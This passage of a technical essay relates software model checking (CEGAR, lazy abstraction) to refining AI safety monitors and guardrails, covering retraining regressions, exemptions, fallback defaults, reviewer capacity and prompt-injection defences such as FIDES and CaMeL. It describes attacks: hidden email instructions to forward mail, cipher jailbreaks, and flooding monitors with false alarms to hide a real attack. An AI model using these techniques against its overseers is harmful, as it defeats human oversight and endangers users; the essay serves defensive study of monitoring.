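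The operator can come closer to CEGAR by exempting fewer commands, under conditions that a program can check on every run:

| What the operator exempts | A violation that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Any command that runs under the backup job's name | The agent starts a command of its own under that name |
| The backup script, if nobody has changed it since a review | The agent changes the destination in a separate settings file |
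| The unchanged script, with a fixed destination and a password that only allows reading | The script has a flaw that the reviewer overlooked |

The last exemption resembles a CEGAR split only if the reviewer worked out what the script could do on any night, not just what it did on the night of the alarm.

### What retraining can break

Retraining doesn't produce a list of newly exempt cases that someone could review. Researchers who study model updates call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test cases for which this happens. A positive flip is the reverse, so

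change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Retraining can improve the first check's average recall and still make it miss violations it used to catch. Suppose recall rises from 95 violations in 100 to 96. The new version may catch one violation that the old version missed and lose none, or it may catch four that the old version missed and lose three. An operator who compares only the two recall figures can't tell which happened.

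Malware detection offers some of the best measurements. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) updated detectors with successive three-month batches of apps and counted the malware that each update caused them to miss. With common methods that learn mainly from the newest batch, a small neural network stopped detecting about 3% of malware per update, and a simpler linear classifier about 6%. On the dataset where the network stopped detecting 3.4% of malware, it began wrongly flagging only about 0.5% of harmless apps.

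Ghiani and colleagues then added a training penalty for departing from the old model's answers, with extra weight on the cases it had got right. These are the neural network's results on their larger dataset:

| Training method | Malware newly missed per update | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the newest data | 2.9% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| The same, with the penalty | 1.8% | 81.2% | 96.6% |
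| All data so far | 0.5% | 92.3% | 96.0% |

With the penalty, the new detector missed two fifths less of the malware that the old one had caught, but its overall recall fell by almost four percentage points. That makes the penalty a poor choice for a first check, where misses matter most. Training on all the data worked much better. Antivirus companies may have too many samples to do this, but a probe is small enough that its developer often can.

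Language models also show negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them common even after the slightest changes to the training process. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some model updates, with higher rates when the new model was only slightly better. Some of these flips are minor, because on tasks such as summarization a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip.

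Adding a new category to a classifier is especially risky. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that new categories can shrink the margins of the old ones, where a margin is the distance between a case's score and the point at which the answer changes. A slight shift can then reverse an answer that was confident and correct. The paper's method protects the old margins, but the model may then learn the new categories less well. A developer who adds a new type of attack to a monitor faces the same tradeoff.

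### Repairing a rule from counterexamples

Two experiments tested how well language models revise a rule when shown the cases it got wrong. The rules were regular expressions, which are patterns that define a set of text strings (for example, `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits). Security filters often use such patterns, so the task is close to editing a simple first check.

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on writing expressions to match 30 verbal descriptions. A program ran each expression on 24 strings and showed the model up to four strings that the expression had wrongly accepted or rejected. With these counterexamples, the model solved 27 of the 30 tasks within four attempts, compared with 8 when it was only told to correct itself.

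In a longer run, the model's revisions fixed the result for a test string 311 times and broke a correct result 99 times. All 30 expressions eventually passed their 24 tests, but those tests had also supplied the counterexamples. When the program searched for further errors with up to 320 new strings at a time, seven expressions still failed after up to two more repairs. One early solution was supposed to accept only strings of seven or more letters, but it accepted any text that contained seven letters in a row. None of the original tests had exposed the mistake.

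A counterexample is more useful if it represents a whole class of errors. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) combined strings that were wrong for the same reason. Their program showed the model `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings, instead of listing strings such as `S2#run` and `S8#run` separately. On one group of 21 expressions, the model then recovered 18, up from 10.

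These clusters are justified in the same way as a CEGAR split. The program compared the model's expression with the exact target and grouped characters only if they had the same effect at that point. The correction was therefore valid for every string in the cluster. An operator who generalizes from one backup run to all backup runs has no exact target to compare with.

Liu and colleagues also found that models often proposed expressions that contradicted earlier counterexamples, even when the prompt included them. Their program therefore checked each proposal against every counterexample so far and requested a new proposal if one failed. Without this step, the model recovered 14 of the 21 expressions instead of 18.

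### Retraining within hours

Published work on fast retraining deals mostly with missed attacks rather than false alarms, but it shows how quickly a first check can change. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of six jailbreak strategies, used a language model to turn each into about 1,000 similar attacks, and then retrained a prompt-screening classifier. Retraining cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240. For variants the classifier hadn't seen, such as requests in Morse code after training on other ciphers, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15.

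Peng and colleagues reset the classifier's threshold to hold its refusal rate steady, and refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. Their benchmark measures those refusals and the success of the six attack strategies, so it can't show whether the classifier stopped catching other attacks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 as the main way to update its guardrail, a small language model that screens for harmful content. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues report that the guardrail kept its general screening ability, but that result is an average and could hide negative flips.

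Leaving the first check alone is risky too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and saw its miss rate rise from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. After the first month, the retraining needed no human labels because the detector labelled the new data itself.

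This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector misses a completely new kind of attack, it labels the attack as harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. CEGAR avoids this because its replay doesn't rely on the abstract model. Piet and colleagues added a more independent test, which combines a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. This test missed more attacks overall but caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed.

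### Testing a change before relying on it

The simplest precaution is a frozen regression set, a fixed collection of past violations that every new version must still flag. Passing this test guarantees only that the new version catches those cases. If an update loses 3.4% of the violations that the old version caught, a set of 20 drawn at random from those violations has an even chance of containing none of the lost ones. With a set of 100, the chance is about 3%.

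The set also becomes outdated as attackers develop new techniques. OpenAI re-ran known jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards and found no material regressions, but its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI then worked to block them. An update can also make a model more fragile around the stored cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updated models that still classify an example correctly but misclassify it after a slight alteration that the old model would have withstood.

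*Lattice* (2026) describes a system that looks for both false alarms and successful attacks in conversations with a deployed chatbot, and revises the guardrail responsible. It then retests the guardrails on the original cases and on new variants written by another model to get past them. This resembles CEGAR in outline, but the retest can miss attacks that the other model didn't generate.

A second precaution is to keep each exemption narrow and give it a separate check. The filter could pass the backup job only if a small program confirms that the script and destination haven't changed. The filter stays the same for everything else, so any new miss must fall within the exemption. The operator still needs to know that the small program checks the right things, and hundreds of exemptions would be hard to review.

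*Membrane* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. It stores what it learns from each interaction as a separate memory entry, which affects only the queries that retrieve it. When tested on new types of attack, it wrongly refused 3.6–5.4% of harmless queries, while a retrained guardrail refused 17.5–20.4%. Its F1 score was also slightly higher (90.9 against 88.9). *LiSA* (2026) likewise keeps the guardrail fixed and turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance. Both approaches limit how far a mistake can spread, but neither proves that an entry is right for every query that retrieves it.

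The third precaution is to run the old check beside the new one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old model's predictions and choose between the two models, or combine them, case by case. A monitor could escalate whatever either version flags. The second check would still receive every violation that the old version catches, along with every old false alarm, including the backup job. This arrangement suits an update meant to catch more violations, but it can't reduce false alarms.

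A temporary comparison is more useful for that. Suppose the old first check flags 50,000 exchanges a day and the new one flags 42,000, including 38,000 that the old one also flags. That leaves 12,000 that only the old version flags and 4,000 that only the new one does. If the new version misses 3 of the 95 violations that the old one caught, all 3 must be among the 12,000. A second check with 90% recall would find 2.7 of them a day on average.

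During the trial, the two first checks used 20,000 units a day and the second check used 54,000, for a total of 74,000, compared with 60,000 before the change. Afterwards, running the new version alone would use 52,000. The comparison is an efficient way to find negative flips because it searches 12,000 exchanges instead of the 958,000 that the new version passes. But it covers only traffic during the trial, and it can't find flips that the second check also clears.

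### Stricter checks where they are needed

Developers can apply the idea behind lazy abstraction to a monitor by making its settings stricter only for particular users, tools or tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a more cautious setting for accounts it considers higher-risk. In this setting, the model refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would normally answer. OpenAI's monitors also examine more context for these accounts.

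Making the first check stricter only for some traffic can save a lot of computing. Suppose flagged accounts send 1% of the million daily exchanges, and a strict first check escalates half of their traffic instead of 5%. This adds 4,500 escalations a day, whereas applying the same setting to everyone would add 450,000.

The saving is riskier than it is in BLAST, because a monitor's lighter setting can miss violations. BLAST's model is an over-approximation even where it stays coarse, so the tool can't miss a violation there. An attacker with a new account will probably get the monitor's lighter setting. OpenAI points out that users can spread a harmful project over several sessions and accounts, so that each step looks acceptable.

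Loosening a check locally is an exemption, and it carries the same risk as the exemption for the backup job. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program gives vetted security workers fewer restrictions. Under the program, Astra completed 92% of test tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a security flaw), compared with 2.4% under the standard settings. These exploits help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers could use them too.

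OpenAI keeps this exemption fairly narrow. Monitoring continues, members must turn on extra account security, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of a wider range of cybersecurity requests. These measures address two risks that vetting can't remove. Someone may steal a trusted account, or its owner may use it for work OpenAI didn't approve.

### When a monitor can skip a case

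BLAST may skip a node if another node's label allows everything the skipped node's label allows. A monitor would need a similar test, skipping an exchange only if an earlier review has found everything that could happen in it to be harmless.

An exact repeat can meet this condition. If the same script runs with the same inputs and permissions on a system in the same state, the earlier review still applies. For an automated job, a program can check whether all of these match. But few conversations repeat exactly, and even a nightly backup reads a database that has changed since the last run. The reviewer therefore has to establish which differences don't matter.

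Permissions offer a more general test. If a reviewer has established that nothing an agent could do with a certain set of permissions would be a violation, the same is true of any other agent in the same environment whose permissions are all in that set. A program can compare the two sets without judging either agent's intentions. The test doesn't work if the reviewer looked only at what the first agent did.

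Mere resemblance is not enough. "Delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by only one word.

BLAST also reopens covered nodes when a refinement changes the labels they depend on. A monitor's exemptions should lapse in the same way. If the backup job gains permission to write to the live database, the operator has to review the job again, along with every exemption that relied on its old permissions. Exemptions also mustn't depend on one another in a circle. If the operator exempts the backup job because a scanner inspects its output, and exempts the scanner because it reads only trusted backups, a harmful file could pass through both without any check.

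## When refinement stops and when the budget runs out

The CEGAR loop always ends on a finite system, but it can run forever on a program whose numbers can grow without limit. A tool that runs out of time has to report the result as unknown. An operator who refines an AI monitor after every false alarm will never run out of new cases, and so needs a rule for alarms that nobody has resolved.

### Why the loop ends on a finite system

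Clarke and colleagues prove that on a finite system their loop always ends with the right answer. Each refinement splits at least one group of real states, adding at least one group. No group can be empty, so the groups can never outnumber the states. The 12-state example starts with four groups, so it can be refined at most 12 − 4 = 8 times. After eight refinements, every state would have its own group, and the abstract model would be identical to the real system.

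For a large design, this limit is too high to be useful. For the Fujitsu processor, it has about 151 digits, but the prototype needed only three refinements. The loop usually ends because a fairly coarse model is enough to settle the question. When it isn't, the computer runs out of time or memory long before reaching the limit.

### Programs with unlimited numbers

The counting argument fails if a variable can hold any whole number, because the tool can keep splitting groups forever. Henzinger and colleagues prove that lazy abstraction still ends if two conditions hold.

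The first condition, finite trace equivalence, requires the program's states to fall into finitely many groups of trace-equivalent states. Two states are trace-equivalent if the program can carry out exactly the same sequences of steps from both.

The second condition is that the regions, which are the sets of states the tool can describe with its predicates, form no infinite ascending chain. Such a chain is an endless sequence of regions, each containing all of the previous one and more.

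The first condition prevents the tool from refining the same node of its search tree infinitely often. If the search still never ended, its regions would form an infinite ascending chain, which the second condition rules out.

The second condition usually fails when the supply of predicates is unlimited. For example, "x is 0", "x is 0 or 1", "x is 0, 1 or 2" and so on form an infinite ascending chain. A finite list of predicates always meets the condition, because it has only finitely many combinations. Such a list is enough for timed automata, a standard model of systems with clocks. A clock can show infinitely many times, but the automaton's states fall into finitely many equivalent groups, which a finite list of predicates can describe.

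The loop has something to find when a program either reaches a forbidden state or has a finite set of predicates that proves it can't. Henzinger and colleagues show that this condition is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether it holds for every program.

Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it eventually halts. Henzinger and colleagues turn any such machine M into a second machine for which the answer to their question is yes exactly when M halts. An algorithm that always answered the question would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

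A long enough search can confirm a "yes" by running the program and trying every finite set of predicates in turn, but no method can always confirm a "no". After a tool has refined for an hour, its user often can't tell whether one more predicate would complete the proof or no finite set will.

### A loop that refinement never finishes

The tool may run forever even when three predicates would be enough. Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (2006), give this example:

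1. Set x to i and y to j.
2. While x is not 0, subtract 1 from both x and y.
3. If i equals j, check that y is 0.

The check never fails. If i and j are both 5, x and y count down together from 5 and reach 0 at the same time.

Suppose the tool collects its predicates by working backwards along each false alarm. The first false alarm skips the loop, the second goes round it once, and so on:

| Times round the loop | New predicates |
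|---|---|
| 0 | i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 |
| 1 | x = 1, y = 1, i = 1, j = 1 |
| 2 | x = 2, y = 2, i = 2, j = 2 |

After the second alarm, the tool recognizes 0 and 1 but treats all other numbers alike. In its model, x could be 2 while y is 50. Two rounds later x is 0, y is 48, and the check fails. The tool removes this alarm by learning to recognize 2, and the next alarm starts with x at 3.

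The tool needs the predicate x = y. If i equals j, then x = y holds before the loop, and subtracting 1 from both keeps it true, so when x reaches 0, y is 0 too. Together with i = j and x = 0, this predicate proves the program correct for every starting value. But x = y never appears in the list, because each false alarm involves particular numbers and the tool adds predicates only about those numbers. According to Jhala and McMillan, predicates from ordinary interpolants can diverge in the same way.

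### Two ways to make refinement more reliable

No method can finish on every correct program, so *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking* (Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, 2002) compares refinement with an imaginary method that has an oracle. The imaginary method generalizes by dropping conditions, for example replacing "x is at least 0 and at most n" with "x is at least 0". The oracle tells it which conditions to drop and when.

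They prove that if the oracle's method can find a proof by working backwards from the error, then refinement that collects its predicates backwards will find one too, without an oracle. This property, which they call relative completeness, doesn't hold for refinement that works forwards. One of their programs begins with an endless loop that adds 1 to x, and the error lies behind two contradictory tests, y = 25 and y ≠ 25. Forward refinement keeps producing predicates about the loop (x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on), while backward refinement reaches the tests on y and finishes in four rounds.

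This guarantee doesn't help with Jhala and McMillan's program. It covers only proofs that use predicates found by working backwards, and x = y isn't among them.

Jhala and McMillan limit the predicates the tool may use. At level 0, the only number a predicate may contain is 0. At level 1 it may also contain 1 and −1, and so on. The tool moves up a level only when it meets a false alarm that it can't rule out with the predicates it has. For the path that goes round the loop once, an unrestricted tool might choose x = i − 1 and y = j − 1. At level 0 it can't use 1, so it has to find a more general predicate, such as "if i = j, then x = y", which is enough to prove the program correct.

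This method always finishes if some finite set of predicates can prove the property. Each level has finitely many predicates, so the tool can't stay at one level forever. The predicates in that set all belong to some level, and the tool never needs to go beyond it. If no such set exists, the tool may run forever, so the result is consistent with the undecidability theorem.

The restriction makes each step harder, because the tool must determine whether any proof exists within the current level. In *Relaxed Stratification* (2015), Terauchi and Unno consider this a heavy burden for many of the theories that tools use, and propose a looser restriction that keeps the guarantee.

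### When a tool reports "unknown"

A practical tool stops at a time limit and reports "unknown", which is neither a pass nor an alarm. Even UAutomizer left more than half of its competition tasks unsolved.

Ball and colleagues point out that a suitable method can run forever only on correct programs. If a program has a bug, some finite run reaches it, and a tool that checks longer and longer runs will eventually find it. But a long search isn't evidence that the program is correct, because a bug may appear only in a run slightly longer than any the tool has tried.

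Someone still has to decide what to do with an "unknown". Beyer and colleagues found a safe answer when they combined BLAST with CCured, a tool that protects C programs against invalid uses of memory. CCured first proves as many memory accesses safe as it can with a quick analysis. Before each of the others, it inserts a check that stops the program if the access would be invalid. These checks slow the program down, so BLAST then examines them one by one:

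- If BLAST proves that the access is always safe, the check is unnecessary and the programmer can remove it.
- If BLAST finds a run that makes the check fail, the programmer has a bug to fix.
- If BLAST runs out of time, the check stays.

In the third case, the program stays protected and only loses some speed. The two tools run in tiers, starting with the one that needs less computation. Because the default is safe, Beyer and colleagues could give BLAST a time limit without making the program less safe.

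### Why a monitor's work doesn't end

Neither the finite limit nor the 2002 termination theorem applies to an AI monitor in practice. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so no service will ever process them all. CEGAR can stop without checking every state once it proves the property on a coarse model, but a monitor that learns from examples has no such proof. A week without false alarms is evidence about that week's traffic, and later traffic may be different.

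The monitored model also changes, so an operator who has finished tuning a monitor for one model may have to start again with the next. When Claude Fable 5.1 proved more capable at hacking than Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the new model's classifiers, so they continue to block some harmless requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to block a request than the classifiers on Opus 5, a less capable model.

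Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one round of this work. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had no classifier that could reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related interventions by about 85%. The new classifier still blocks requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

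Refining a monitor can also go wrong in the same way as the x = 0, x = 1 example. Suppose a filter flags a backup file with December 1 in its name, and the operator exempts that file. The next night, the filter flags the December 2 file. The operator could forbid exemptions that mention particular dates, much as Jhala and McMillan restrict numbers, which would force a more general exemption. But exempting all backup files might let a violation through, whereas adding x = y can't hide one.

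Without a proof to aim for, the operator has to decide when another refinement is worth the effort. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm and a careful exemption takes four hours to write and test, the exemption saves time only if it prevents more than 120 alarms. The exemption also has to be safe, which this calculation doesn't measure.

The whole monitor can also end up with the equivalent of an "unknown". Pona and colleagues' Calibrate-Then-Delegate method returns no policy if it can't certify the required accuracy. The operator then has to collect more labelled cases, find a better expert, accept a lower target or postpone the launch. Lowering the target is quickest, but it weakens the guarantee.

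### What to do with an unresolved alarm

An alarm is unresolved if no check has established whether it is real, or if the checks disagree. The operator can choose what happens in the meantime:

| Default | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The operator prevents the violation | A user doesn't get legitimate help |
| Allow | The violation goes ahead | The user notices nothing |
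| Delay | The violation waits for a decision | Legitimate work waits too |
| Use a weaker model | The user gets less dangerous help | The user gets a less capable answer |
| Page a person | The violation may continue until someone stops it | Someone loses time on a needless interruption |

The best choice depends on the alarm. Blocking makes sense when a violation could be catastrophic, and allowing makes sense when it would be minor and easy to reverse. Delaying works for an overnight job but not when someone needs an answer now.

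Anthropic chose the weaker model as the fallback for Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an Opus model usually answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1*. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Opus's own safeguards may also block the request.

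If users have turned off automatic switching, the same alarm triggers a pause instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

A fallback can serve users far better than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93.18%. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the test after Fable 5 had refused. Since these were exam questions, most of the refusals were presumably false alarms. Across all of Vals AI's main tests, however, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the loss was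 concentrated in a few subjects.

This default works because the main danger is the stronger model's extra ability. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 can give a malicious user less help with biology than Fable 5 can. The default would not help with an agent that is about to delete the wrong files, because a weaker model can delete them too. In that case, the operator could substitute an action that is easy to undo, such as moving the files to a recycle bin.

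Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers objected. Tech Jacks Solutions dates the change to June 11, after which flagged requests went visibly to Opus 4.8.

Secrecy may make it harder for an attacker to learn what sets off the classifier. But a legitimate user may then rely on a poor answer, and can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Anthropic now asks users to report requests that its classifiers wrongly blocked, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards.

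For internal work with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose to page people who can stop the work. This allows for human judgment, but unless the system also pauses the agent, paging someone is close to allowing the action. An agent that runs one command every five seconds completes 120 commands if the person takes ten minutes to respond. OpenAI was stricter about work that lacked the required safeguards, including monitoring, and paused it until it complied.

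For outside customers, OpenAI's system intervenes automatically when it detects severe misalignment. Fast Company Middle East reported that the company acknowledged these checks can also pause legitimate work.

### How many reviewers it takes

Any default that waits for a person depends on having enough people. If one reviewer can handle 200 alarms a day, then

reviewers needed each day = alarms per day ÷ 200.

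The first check in the running example raises 50,000 alarms a day, which would need 250 reviewers on duty each day. If a second check reduced these to 500, three reviewers would be enough. If the service runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the operator has to employ 350 people in the first case and five in the second.

Reviewing 200 alarms at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves little time for difficult cases. An agent's transcript can be long, and a reviewer who needs 20 minutes for each could handle only about 20 a day. The 500 alarms would then need 25 reviewers.

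OpenAI's experience suggests that a small team can be enough to review alerts if the automated checks are selective. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's internal monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts that needed human review, or about seven a day, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None set off the highest level of alert. With so few alerts, people can review each one carefully, but the count doesn't measure how many violations the monitor missed.

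### What a surge does

A service with enough reviewers for an average day can still have too few on other days, because alarms often arrive in groups. A new model, a faulty update to the first check or a popular piece of software can set off the same alarm thousands of times.

A little spare reviewing capacity makes a large difference to how long a backlog lasts. Suppose three reviewers can handle 600 alarms a day and usually receive 500. If 5,000 arrive one day, 4,400 are still waiting at the end of it. The reviewers can reduce that backlog by only 100 a day, so clearing it takes another 44 days. Five reviewers, who can handle 1,000 a day, would have 4,000 alarms left over and clear them in eight more days.

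If the service blocks unresolved requests by default, 4,400 users are still without an answer at the end of the first day. An attacker might also get other people's requests blocked by planting text in web pages or files that the model reads, since Anthropic's classifiers check those too.

If the service allows unresolved requests, an attacker can hide among false alarms. With 5,000 alarms in random order, the reviewers have a 12% chance of reaching any particular one on the first day. An attacker who can create thousands of harmless alarms might do so just before the real attack.

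If the service delays requests and reviewers take them in order, the last of the 5,000 waits more than eight days. An alarm that arrives the next day waits about a week, even though the surge is over. Managers may then press reviewers to work faster, which could make them miss more violations.

Using a weaker model avoids the queue because it can answer without a human decision. The service only needs enough computing capacity to run it, but more users get weaker answers. Paging is the most fragile of the five because a person who receives hundreds of pages in an hour can't investigate them all, and any work the system hasn't paused continues.

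Operators can also make a deliberate surge more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has produced any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, the charge applied to biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced language models, the categories where the classifiers' false alarm rates were lowest. Requests blocked at that stage in other categories are free, so fewer legitimate users pay for the classifiers' mistakes.

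Grouping alarms by cause can shorten the queue. If 4,000 of the 5,000 come from the same script, a reviewer can investigate the script once instead of reading 4,000 nearly identical alarms. The reviewer still has to confirm that the runs don't differ in any way that matters, because one wrong decision would clear all 4,000.

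## First checks that can be proved never to miss

Some first checks for AI systems can be proved never to miss a certain kind of violation. They track where data came from, which command an agent is about to run, or what a program can do, rather than judging whether a text is harmful. Software can record or compute these facts exactly, so such a check, unlike a probe trained on examples, can meet the premises of the soundness theorem.

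### Labels that spread

The best-studied checks of this kind protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data rather than trying to recognize such instructions. Each label records whether the data came from a trusted source and lists the people who may read it.

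When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES gives a language model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, the text it receives as input. It is hard to work out which parts of a long context influenced a given sentence, so FIDES over-approximates by treating all of them as influences. If an agent reads an email from a stranger and then decides to pay the rent, the decision counts as untrusted even if the email had nothing to do with it. The labels cover every direct influence and many that never happened, much as existential abstraction keeps every real transition and adds some false ones.

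Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows a message to go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything it draws on. Neither policy depends on wording, so rephrasing or encoding the instructions doesn't help an attacker.

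### An email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent that has labels and a policy. FIDES has these too, but it also keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

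| Step | Ordinary agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Context is trusted | Context is trusted |
| The agent fetches the emails | Their text enters the context, which becomes untrusted | The text goes into a variable, and the model sees only the variable's name |
| A model writes the summary | The main model writes it | A separate model with no tools writes it into a second variable |
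| The agent sends the message | The policy blocks it | The policy allows it |

The ordinary agent raises a false alarm here because it decided to send the message after reading untrusted text, even though its user had asked for the message. In FIDES, the main model chooses the action and the recipient without seeing the emails, and the program fills in the summary afterwards. The hidden instruction can reach only the separate model, which cannot forward anything.

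The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the separate model to leave it empty. The operator could prevent this by requiring trusted content in the message too, but then the policy would block the whole task.

In other tasks, the main model needs some information from the untrusted data. For example, if the user wants the agent to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the main model needs to know whether an email contains such a request. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no, and then show the main model the answer. Strictly, the answer makes the context untrusted, so the original policy would block the event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts yes-or-no answers, because a single one is unlikely to carry an attack.

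This changes the rule, and an attacker can now create a calendar event by sending a fake meeting request. Giving separate labels to an email's sender, date and text is closer to a CEGAR refinement, because it leaves the rule unchanged. It is safe as long as each new label is correct, for instance if the mail server has authenticated the sender's address.

### What the proof covers, and what it costs

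Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into anything an outsider can see. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a medical result and books a specialist only if the result is positive. Anyone who sees the booking can guess the result, even if the booking doesn't mention it. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

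The FIDES evaluation used the language model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The first column shows the number of successful prompt injections. The others show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the average gives each setting equal weight.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
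| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The zeros depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 20 successes against the ordinary agent with a policy and three against FIDES with a policy. Costa and colleagues checked all of these by hand and discounted them. In some, the policy had blocked the action. In others, the attacker had only altered some text or obtained something the policy permits, such as a Slack message with no link in it. The policy stopped everything it forbids, as a sound check should. An operator who also wants to block Slack messages without links would need a stricter policy.

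Adding the policy to the ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, and FIDES recovered only some of them. FIDES with a policy finished 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. About 24 of those points were lost even without the policy, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. A stronger reasoning model can reduce this part of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old by now, so current ones should lose less.

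The policy accounts for the other 11 points or so, and a better model will help less with these. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. An honest bill and a forged one get the same label, so the policy has to block both. It can allow a payment only if someone approves it or vouches for the source of the bill.

### Writing the plan first

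CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is similar but fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as versions of Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL uses a privileged language model that receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts the value the plan needs, and the interpreter records where the value came from and who may read it.

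These records close a gap in Willison's pattern. Suppose the plan is to send a report to the address in the latest email. An attacker who writes that email can supply their own address without changing the plan. CaMeL records that the address came from an email, so a policy can stop the report from being sent there.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a weakness in writing CaMeL's plan in Python. A Python program can change a variable's type as it runs, jump elsewhere when an error occurs and inspect its own code. These features make the plan hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

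CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs. This brings agent security very close to model checking, since the plan is a small program that a tool can examine as a whole. Temporal logic can also express liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, which matters because an agent that does nothing would satisfy every safety policy.

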